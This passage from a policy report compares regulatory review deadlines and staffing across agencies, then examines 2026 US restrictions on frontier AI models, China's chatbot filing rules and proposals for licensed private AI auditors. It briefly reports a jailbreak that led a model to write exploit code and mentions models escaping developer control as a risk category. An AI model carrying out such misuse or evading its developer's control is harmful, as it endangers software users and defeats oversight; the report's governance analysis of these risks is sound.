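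In a passage that Psychiatric Times quotes, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argued that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews just as efficient without the added safety risk. Carpenter's earlier work on staffing supports the claim about efficiency. But if Olson is right that the FDA's new incentives also sped up reviews, removing the deadlines would slow them down.

The FDA seems to have hurried some approvals even though a missed deadline would not have put any drug on sale. Deemed approval would add to the pressure. A regulator could reduce the risk of hurried approvals by allowing a short extension when a reviewer records a specific unresolved safety question, as long as reviewers can't use it for every file.

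### How agencies stop the clock

A regulator that controls which days count toward a deadline can meet it without deciding any sooner. One way is to start the count later. The EPA screens each chemical notice for completeness, usually within three days, and the 90-day period begins only when the notice passes. One manufacturer told GAO that it spent six weeks dealing with technical errors in the EPA's submission system before the agency considered its notice complete.

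Once a review has begun, the regulator can pause the clock while it waits for answers, as the FDA does with medical devices. The EPA can ask a chemical company to agree to a suspension. The company can refuse, but it then risks a decision based on incomplete evidence, which is likely to mean tighter restrictions.

Regulators can also extend the deadline or set a new one, as the FDA does when a drug company answers a deficiency letter. The EPA may add up to 90 days for good cause, bringing the total to at most 180. If a company withdraws an application and resubmits it, the review period starts over, and the second application's record doesn't include the first wait.

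Pausing a review deadline is often reasonable. In April 2025, 55 chemical notices were waiting for information from the companies that submitted them, and the EPA could not assess test results it did not have. If the law banned all pauses, reviewers might have to refuse applications that applicants could have completed with another month. But agencies can also use pauses to hide their own delays, and this is difficult to prevent.

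TSCA's 180-day maximum does little to prevent this, since a company whose review runs past it still has to wait for permission to sell. The 2016 law also tells the EPA to refund the company's fee if it misses the deadline, unless the company caused the delay. But a refund leaves the agency with less money to hire the reviewers it lacks.

The Senate draft of 2026 would stop the EPA from citing its own delays as a reason to request more time, even if it had lost staff through no fault of its own. A draft that the House considered in January would set interim deadlines for each review. Bergeson & Campbell report that the EPA would have to assign a health assessor within 10 days, meet the company within 30 and explain any deadline it missed. These steps would show early on if a file was sitting untouched, but the meetings would also take reviewers' time.

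A goal for total time, like the one for medical devices, gives the agency less reason to pause the clock, but it can penalise reviewers when a company is slow to answer. The agency could avoid this by publishing its own time alongside the total, as long as it also reports an application that is withdrawn and resubmitted as a single wait.

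## How AI models were cleared for release in the United States and China

In 2026 the American government tested and restricted frontier models without a licensing law, a published standard or a deadline for officials to respond. China has required government review of most public chatbots since August 2023, and approved more than 200 generative AI services in 2024.

### The American events of 2026

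In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and chose to give it only to a handful of partners, through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing. In May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on renegotiated terms.

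President Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the security agencies a larger role. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. The order does not limit how long the public waits after the partners get the model.

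The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. But it does not change agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards against misuse, went on general release. On 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

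Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the directive, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's account against the government's reasons.

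Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let Mythos return to a select group, which included over 100 American companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. The department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic says these include giving the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, assigning technical staff to work beside the evaluators, and providing computing power for government tests.

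While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it was complying because this looked like the quickest way to a broad release, but that such a process should not become the long-term default.

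CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

A week later, the administration had begun deciding which companies could get early access to the newest models, according to two people cited in the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own partners.

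The White House finished the voluntary framework required by the June order in time for the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as one of the open questions.

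Meanwhile, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico's sources as saying that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior American official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had since dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

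On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on what it now calls "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented both as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six developers joined the accord. The task force that carries it out may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Yet on 9 October the task force told developers they must report security incidents involving their models.

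### Applying the four tests of a de facto ban

The two restrictions of June 2026 meet some of the four tests for a full de facto ban but not all.

| Test | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale unlawful without approval | Met for foreign users, and Anthropic couldn't separate them from the rest | Not met, since OpenAI agreed to a request |
| No decision within the useful life | Not met: back after 19 days | Not met: general release after 13 days |
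| No published standard | Met | Met |
| No timely appeal | Probably met | Probably met, as there was no formal decision to appeal |

The waits were short even compared with the time between AI model releases. In 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 after 97 days. A 13-day delay is about 13% of that time, and a 19-day delay about 20%. Both delays still hurt the companies somewhat, particularly because some competitors were free to release their models. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after Fable went offline.

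Fable's case differs from the others in this report because the government withdrew a product already on sale. The directive explicitly banned access for foreign nationals. American users also lost access, as a side effect that the directive did not require. Unlike a slow approval, a recall disrupts customers who have started to rely on a product.

Anthropic got Fable back after 19 days by negotiating with the officials who had restricted it. A court would have had to act within that time to be of any use. The June order would not have helped Anthropic in court, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

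Dean Ball had expected a much worse outcome. In Hyperdimensional, while GPT-5.6 was in limited preview, he called the June order a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, not even the administration. He argued that with no standard to meet, every request for general release would be refused. OpenAI, which later hired Ball, had a model awaiting release at the time.

Events soon contradicted the prediction. The government allowed Fable's return and GPT-5.6's general release within about two weeks, and did so weeks before finishing its own framework. GPT-5.6 is the better counterexample, because Ball was writing about models at least as capable as Mythos, and a source had told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The September launches are weaker evidence against the prediction. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models may have fallen below the threshold for review, and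 outsiders can't tell because the threshold is classified.

Ball's complaint about the missing standard has held up better. The July releases showed that developers could satisfy officials, but not what another developer would have to do. Anthropic had made a prediction like Ball's on 12 June, when it said that new releases would essentially halt if models across the industry were recalled over one narrow jailbreak. That didn't happen either. Either officials stopped applying such a strict standard or they never meant to apply it to everyone, and outsiders can't tell which because the reasons haven't been published.

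### Whether too few reviewers caused the delays

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that CAISI had tested the Anthropic models days before they went offline. The results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which Transformer attributes to a struggle among people with access to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Neither the agencies nor the AI companies are legally required to follow CAISI's advice.

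Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, poor test results can't have been the reason for the shutdown.

The government had two cases, and officials gave both close attention, whereas files usually sit unopened when reviewers are scarce. Ball writes that CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis and could not even communicate with other agencies, which would mean that the government had reviewers but kept them idle. Transformer's sources say that testing continued. On either account, disagreement among officials and the lack of an agreed standard explain the June delays better than a shortage of testers does.

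The number of offices that had to agree probably mattered too, because any one of them can delay a release, however quickly the others work. Before OpenAI's preview began, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

A lack of capacity may still have weakened the reviews. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI is much smaller and has far less money, and it may also have shared its findings privately. But the comparison makes the September request hard to justify on safety grounds, because the request held back UK AISI, which has the better public record.

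The request could also have lengthened reviews. If American and British testers each need two weeks and work at the same time, a developer waits two weeks. If the British testers have to wait for the Americans to finish, the developer must either wait four weeks or release the model without the British results. Companies that release models every few months would probably not wait.

The workload may grow, because the NSA wants access to "all" AI models, as its deputy director said in August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). CAISI, now called CAISSI, keeps the unclassified work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing, which it does under voluntary agreements, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

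Nobody outside the government can yet tell whether these reviews would catch a dangerous model. The measures that help detect rubber-stamping depend on published records, and Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. CAISI has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, so the halt either did not cover every foreign model or did not last.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since developers could train a model to do badly on a test they had seen, but that reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, such as how long a review may take or who qualifies as a trusted partner.

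### How critics and defenders read the American approach

The libertarian Cato Institute, which published Londoño's article, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress both think the government created a licensing system without admitting it, but they disagree about what should replace it.

Londoño mainly worries about arbitrary power. He argues that an established agency such as the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, whereas the government acted against Anthropic with a tool that nobody had expected it to use and justified this with verbal evidence. He also thinks companies that refuse the voluntary tests will now expect retaliation. He wants Congress to write a law that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do.

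The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, is more concerned with political favouritism. He writes that under secret rules the White House could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party's. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

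Whether the system is voluntary depends on what would happen to a company that refused. Conner thinks OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's treatment in mind. Bove offers some support for this, citing a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so OpenAI may have had more than one reason to agree.

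The government's defenders have given two explanations that are hard to reconcile. The source told Axios that the administration had intervened because of GPT-5.6's abilities and wanted to be sure of adequate safeguards, adding, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber." That describes a rule for a class of models. The White House official who later denied giving a green light said that companies alone decide whether to release their models, which would mean there is no rule.

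The first explanation is the stronger one. A model that can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert could do a lot of damage in a few weeks, and no law gave the government a more suitable way to check it. Ball, despite his criticism, writes that the administration was right that something had to be done. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a law to set out the process. None of this explains why the government kept its framework secret after August, when the emergency had passed.

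### China's filing system

China reviews AI services under a published law, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. Companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China don't have to file.

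The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the system with its provincial offices. A company tests its own service and writes a security report. It sends the report to the provincial office, along with its terms of service, the rules its data labellers follow, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model themselves. If they are satisfied, they send the file to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews it again and issues a filing number.

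A Chinese technical standard of February 2024, TC260-003, set numerical pass marks for companies. It lists 31 risks, including inciting people to subvert state power, discrimination, and leaking trade secrets or personal data. A company must have at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000. On separate lists of questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer, so a developer can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject. People must also check at least 4,000 samples of the training data and find at least 96% acceptable. A national standard that builds on TC260-003 took effect in November 2025.

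The CAC reported that 238 services completed the process in 2024, bringing the total to 302. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. Products that only connect to a model already on the list can use a simpler registration with the provincial office, and 105 did so in 2024.

Approval in China commonly takes months. The related rules on algorithm filings give officials 30 working days once the paperwork is complete, but preparing the file, answering questions and passing two levels of review take longer. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and could not open it to the general public until 31 August. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed on its first attempt for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months.

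These waits support the James Madison Institute's complaint about a Chinese bottleneck, but they don't amount to a ban. If the average wait was four months and nearly every applicant eventually passed, then by Little's law about 80 services would have been waiting at any time in 2024. An agency can have a queue of that size indefinitely and still keep up with new applications.

### Why China can approve so many services

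The CAC could be approving hundreds of services because it has many reviewers, asks narrow questions, or doesn't check closely. It does not publish how many staff review AI services. Provincial offices clearly help by sharing the first stage of the work, and applicants do most of the testing themselves.

Narrow questions probably matter more. An official can ask every chatbot the same political questions and check the answers against a pass mark, and much of this requires no knowledge of how the model works. Testing whether a model can break into a well-defended network takes skilled people, realistic targets and repeated attempts, and the tests need replacing as models improve.

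The review appears to be more than a formality on the subjects it covers. Companies that fail and adjust their models to try again have changed their products because of it, which would seldom happen if officials were rubber-stamping applications. But the CAC's lists name only the services that passed, and without the number that failed or gave up, nobody can calculate how often the review changes an outcome.

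The Chinese system also seems to review a service much more thoroughly than each new model behind it. DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024 and its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and offered both through its public chatbot. The releases were less than four weeks apart, so a full review lasting months could not have taken place between them. This approach saves a great deal of work, and it suits a regulator concerned with what a chatbot tells the public, because a company can reuse its keyword lists and filters with a new model. It would suit an American regulator much less, because the White House acted in June over abilities that had appeared with a new model.

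China publishes its pass marks, so applicants at least know what to aim for, which they did not under the American framework. An American regulator could publish similar marks for how often safeguards must block known jailbreaks, as Anthropic did for its own classifier. But the Chinese standard has no test of hacking ability, so a model could meet every pass mark and still be as dangerous as Mythos.

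## Review by accredited private bodies

China's internet regulator can clear hundreds of AI services partly because applicants do most of the testing. A government that doesn't trust applicants to test their own products can have private reviewers do it instead. The state accredits or licenses the reviewers, and the applicant hires and pays one of them. Officials then check the reviewer's work or use its recommendation to make their decision.

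Accredited private bodies can relieve a shortage of government reviewers. A private body can pay more than the civil service, buy equipment quickly and take on staff when applications increase. The state still needs people who can tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, but it may need fewer of them than it would need to do the reviews itself.

Applicants choose and pay their reviewer, so a reviewer that often refuses products may lose customers to one that doesn't. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested how much this matters in a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Under these rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that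 a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several rules together, so it can't show which one mattered most.

### Outside reviewers for American medical devices

In a 1996 pilot, the FDA began letting private companies review some 510(k) files, which cover devices that resemble ones already on sale. Congress wrote the programme into law the next year. The manufacturer pays the outside reviewer's price instead of the FDA's fee. The reviewer sends the file and a recommendation to the FDA, which has 30 days to decide. The highest-risk devices are not eligible.

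For years FDA staff routinely reviewed files that outside reviewers had already examined, and the agency promised to stop in the fee agreement that took effect in 2017. Suppose a review takes 20 hours, and the FDA spends another 10 hours checking each file reviewed outside. Sending out 100 files then saves the agency 1,000 hours but raises the total skilled work from 2,000 hours to 3,000. If the FDA repeats the whole review, it saves no time.

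The agency understandably rechecked the reviews, since it would get the blame for a bad clearance whoever did the review. An AI regulator would be in the same position. It could save more time by repeating a random sample of reviews in full than by skimming all of them, and would also learn which reviewers to trust.

### Europe's notified bodies

In the European Union, a manufacturer of any but the lowest-risk medical devices pays a notified body to certify its product. Member states designate these bodies, which are mostly private companies, and the manufacturer can choose one in any member state. The EU has no equivalent of the FDA for most medical devices.

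Confidence in the system fell after 2010, when French inspectors discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company's quality system. In 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules that required more clinical evidence and required every notified body to apply for designation again.

The new system soon ran short of reviewers. In a January 2023 proposal, the European Commission counted 36 notified bodies designated under the new device rules. By October 2022, these bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. They expected to reach about 7,000 certificates by May 2024, but more than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire in the first five months of that year. Manufacturers drop some products and combine others, so they needed fewer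 new certificates than old ones, but not few enough to close the gap.

In 2020, the EU postponed the start of the device rules by a year because of the pandemic. In 2023 it gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to get new certificates. It granted similar extensions for diagnostic tests in 2022 and 2024. Hospitals could therefore keep buying existing devices, but patients had to wait years longer for the stricter checks.

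Manufacturers paid the reviewers, so low public pay can't explain this shortage. Officials had to vet each notified body before it could start, and every file then needed more work. Some manufacturers also applied late or sent incomplete files. A government that wants private reviewers for AI should expect a queue for accreditation as well.

The EU AI Act also uses notified bodies, but only for some high-risk systems. Developers can themselves assess most high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A biometric system may need a notified body if its developer hasn't followed recognised technical standards. When AI is part of a product that already needs outside certification, as many medical devices do, the product's notified body also checks the AI requirements. This adds work for bodies that were already short of staff.

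In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to no later than December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It blamed missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The Act leaves frontier models themselves to the Commission's AI Office, and notified bodies have no role in approving them.

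### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates far more. Boeing's own employees approve much of the company's design work on the FAA's behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all such work itself.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off MCAS, a flight-control system that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not know this when they assessed what training pilots needed.

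The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by late 2016. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the company's approval unit, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. House investigators obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents from the unit reported undue pressure.

Delegation was only part of the failure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which can happen to a fully staffed agency too. Outside auditors would also be more independent than a manufacturer's own employees. But the FAA had delegated so much that few of its engineers understood the whole system, which made it harder for them to notice what Boeing had left out. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who do delegated work and lets it fine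 companies that interfere with that work.

### Auditing the developer instead of each model

Dean Ball has made the most detailed case for delegating AI oversight, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposed that developers could opt in to oversight by a private body that the government had authorised. If the body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. The government could authorise several bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

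These bodies would examine the whole company, including its security, its research practices and the models it uses only internally. Ball argues that individual models are a poor target for regulation because developers already change them almost weekly. A legal threshold based on computing power also becomes outdated quickly. As training gets cheaper, a rule meant for the largest companies starts to cover small ones that can't afford to comply.

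A certified developer would not need separate approval for each new model, so a shortage of auditors would not delay releases. However, nobody outside the company would have to test a new model's abilities before the public gets it. If an auditor visits in January and a model with unexpected hacking skills comes out in March, the certificate may have little bearing on that model.

Ball argued in Hyperdimensional in 2026 that the auditors should be private because they would need to pay salaries far above government scales, buy large amounts of computing power quickly, and invent new methods, such as continuous audits carried out partly by AI. Foreign governments might also trust a private body more than an American agency whose policies change with each administration. One body could specialise in cyber risks, another in biological risks, and a third in how a company controls AI that helps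 to build better AI.

Certification could be compulsory, but Ball thinks other pressures might be enough. The government could buy only from certified companies, and an uncertified developer would probably struggle to find insurance or sell to banks and other regulated businesses.

Ball accepts the serious criticism that auditors would at first mostly check whether a developer follows a safety plan it wrote itself, so a developer could pass by promising little. He answers that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent plan, that the leading labs are best placed to try, and that auditors who work inside several labs would quickly learn which practices should become standards. This is plausible, but it gives AI developers more freedom than Boeing had, since the FAA at least wrote the rules that Boeing's employees applied. Besides his coming job at OpenAI, Ball had another interest in the matter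 through his affiliation with Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of auditing.

### Licensed verifiers in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included a similar idea in the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI. This organization would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. CAISI could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or whose methods became obsolete, and could charge fees to both verifiers and developers.

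Europe's experience with medical devices gives reason to doubt the claim in *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

In July the sponsors introduced a revised version of these provisions, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would put a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of licensing. It would also limit the duty to hire a licensed verifier to the largest developers, those that over three years have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The bill was still pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

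To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. It would then report on the developer at least every six months. It would send the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether those fixes were adequate. If five developers qualified, the verifiers would write at least ten regular reports a year, far fewer than the FDA's 4,000 device files, though each report would take much more work.

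Unlike pre-approval, the scheme would let a developer release a model without waiting for the verifier's report. Transformer pointed out that the June draft did not force developers to follow their auditors' recommendations. Under the July bill, regulations would determine when corrective action is compulsory. But a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could order the developer to stop using the model.

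The bill has some protection against lenient verifiers. The under secretary could order a repeat assessment to check a verifier's findings. A verifier would also lose its licence if a developer it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. Fathom supports the bill largely because competing verifiers could improve their methods while the government kept the power to remove bad verifiers.

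That threat would be weaker if there were few verifiers. Suppose only two had licences and one did poor work. Revoking its licence would leave the other with twice as many clients, or leave some developers with nobody to assess them, so officials might hesitate. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which should attract more verifiers but removes another reason for them to be careful.

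The sponsors evidently expected a shortage of verifiers. The duty to hire one would begin a year after the government had licensed a verifier with room for a client, so a shortage would delay the checks but not the models. However, a single licensed verifier would start the one-year period for every developer. If it could handle only two of five companies and no others had opened by the end of that year, the remaining three would be breaking the law and could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Exempting developers who could show that every verifier had turned them away would fix this.

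### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Amodei's June essay proposed outside testing backed by a government veto, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) developed that scheme into a detailed proposal. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* quotes Amodei as saying that officials should use the veto only "in light of third-party assessment". Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism.

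On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). The bill would make the government's power much harder to use than the framework had suggested. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

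The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. The two bills differ more in who may evaluate or stop a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
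|---|---|---|
| Evaluators of the largest developers | Need a licence from the Commerce Department | Register and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if the department persuades it |
| The court's role | Reviews a final order afterwards, and can overturn it if it is unreasonable or unlawful | Decides every question first, without deferring to the department or the evaluators |
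| Stricter standards later | The department can set them | Congress would have to pass a new law |

Safety advocates objected to the bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He noted that a judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving it available.

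The bill would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is now. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Hashim does think the draft handles security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act.

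Bullock's criticism is convincing, and the Gujarat experiment supports it. A ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't help much when the developer can hire someone else next year. The FRONTIER Act has part of the same problem, because its verifiers need a licence but the developer still chooses which one to hire. Poly Implant Prothèse's certifier also had official authorisation. Congress could copy the experiment by having the government assign verifiers and pay them from a fund that all the large developers pay into.

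Anthropic has a better case for involving a court after the government published no reasons for its June directive. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline. During that time, courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds. The secretary would at least have to explain the order in writing, say what would end it and offer a prompt hearing, none of which Anthropic could count on in June.

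But a court that must rule before the government can stop a model could be too slow in an emergency, and a judge who is not allowed to defer to anyone would have to settle technical questions on which specialists disagree. A compromise would let the government stop a model for a week or two while a judge examined the evidence.

An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino said that congressional offices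 had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wants. Mowshowitz replies that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so a weak draft suggests Anthropic would accept a weak law.

The promised revision concerns state laws. Cimino suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints, but this is not a commitment to license evaluators or make models easier to stop.

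### How many evaluators are there?

Nobody has published a reliable count of the people outside AI companies who could carry out these audits. The FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report every year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and their independence. Khan argues that several of the duties listed in OpenAI's plan, including outside audits, depend on things that have yet to be built.

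Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that "we are not starting from nothing", and names six organisations. Only two, METR and Apollo Research, are mainly known for testing frontier models. AVERI and Fathom work on how auditing should be done, and the AI Underwriting Company works on standards and insurance. The sixth, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association founded by the leading developers, so it could hardly pass a test of independence from the industry. The list shows that many people are interested in auditing AI, but it is weak evidence that enough of them could start next year.

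Delegating review to private bodies adds capacity only if it brings in new reviewers or makes existing ones more productive. Suppose 100 people outside the labs can test a frontier model properly, and 30 of them work for the government. If new private bodies pay twice as much and hire 20 of the 30, there are still 100 reviewers, but the government has ten left to check the private bodies' work. Higher pay adds reviewers if it attracts people from the labs or from fields such as computer security and biology, and better equipment can let each reviewer do more.

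AI labs are the most obvious place to find experienced people, but recent employees may own shares in a company they would have to assess, or hope to work there again. A strict independence rule would exclude many of them. A rule that required them to sell their shares and barred them from assessing their former employer for a few years would exclude fewer, but the prospect of a future job at a company they assess could still influence them.

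Dividing the same people among several bodies can also lengthen waits if the law requires a review of each model. In the earlier example, a single team that could complete 20 reviews a year and received 16 applications took three months on average to reach a decision. Two teams, each with half the capacity and half the applications, would take an average of 1/(10 − 8) of a year, or six months. Each review would take twice as long because half as many people would be working on it, and one team might sit idle while the other had a queue. Applicants could recover some of the lost time by choosing the body with the shorter queue, but the government would then have to let them choose their own reviewer.

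## What it would take to staff and fund an AI approval body

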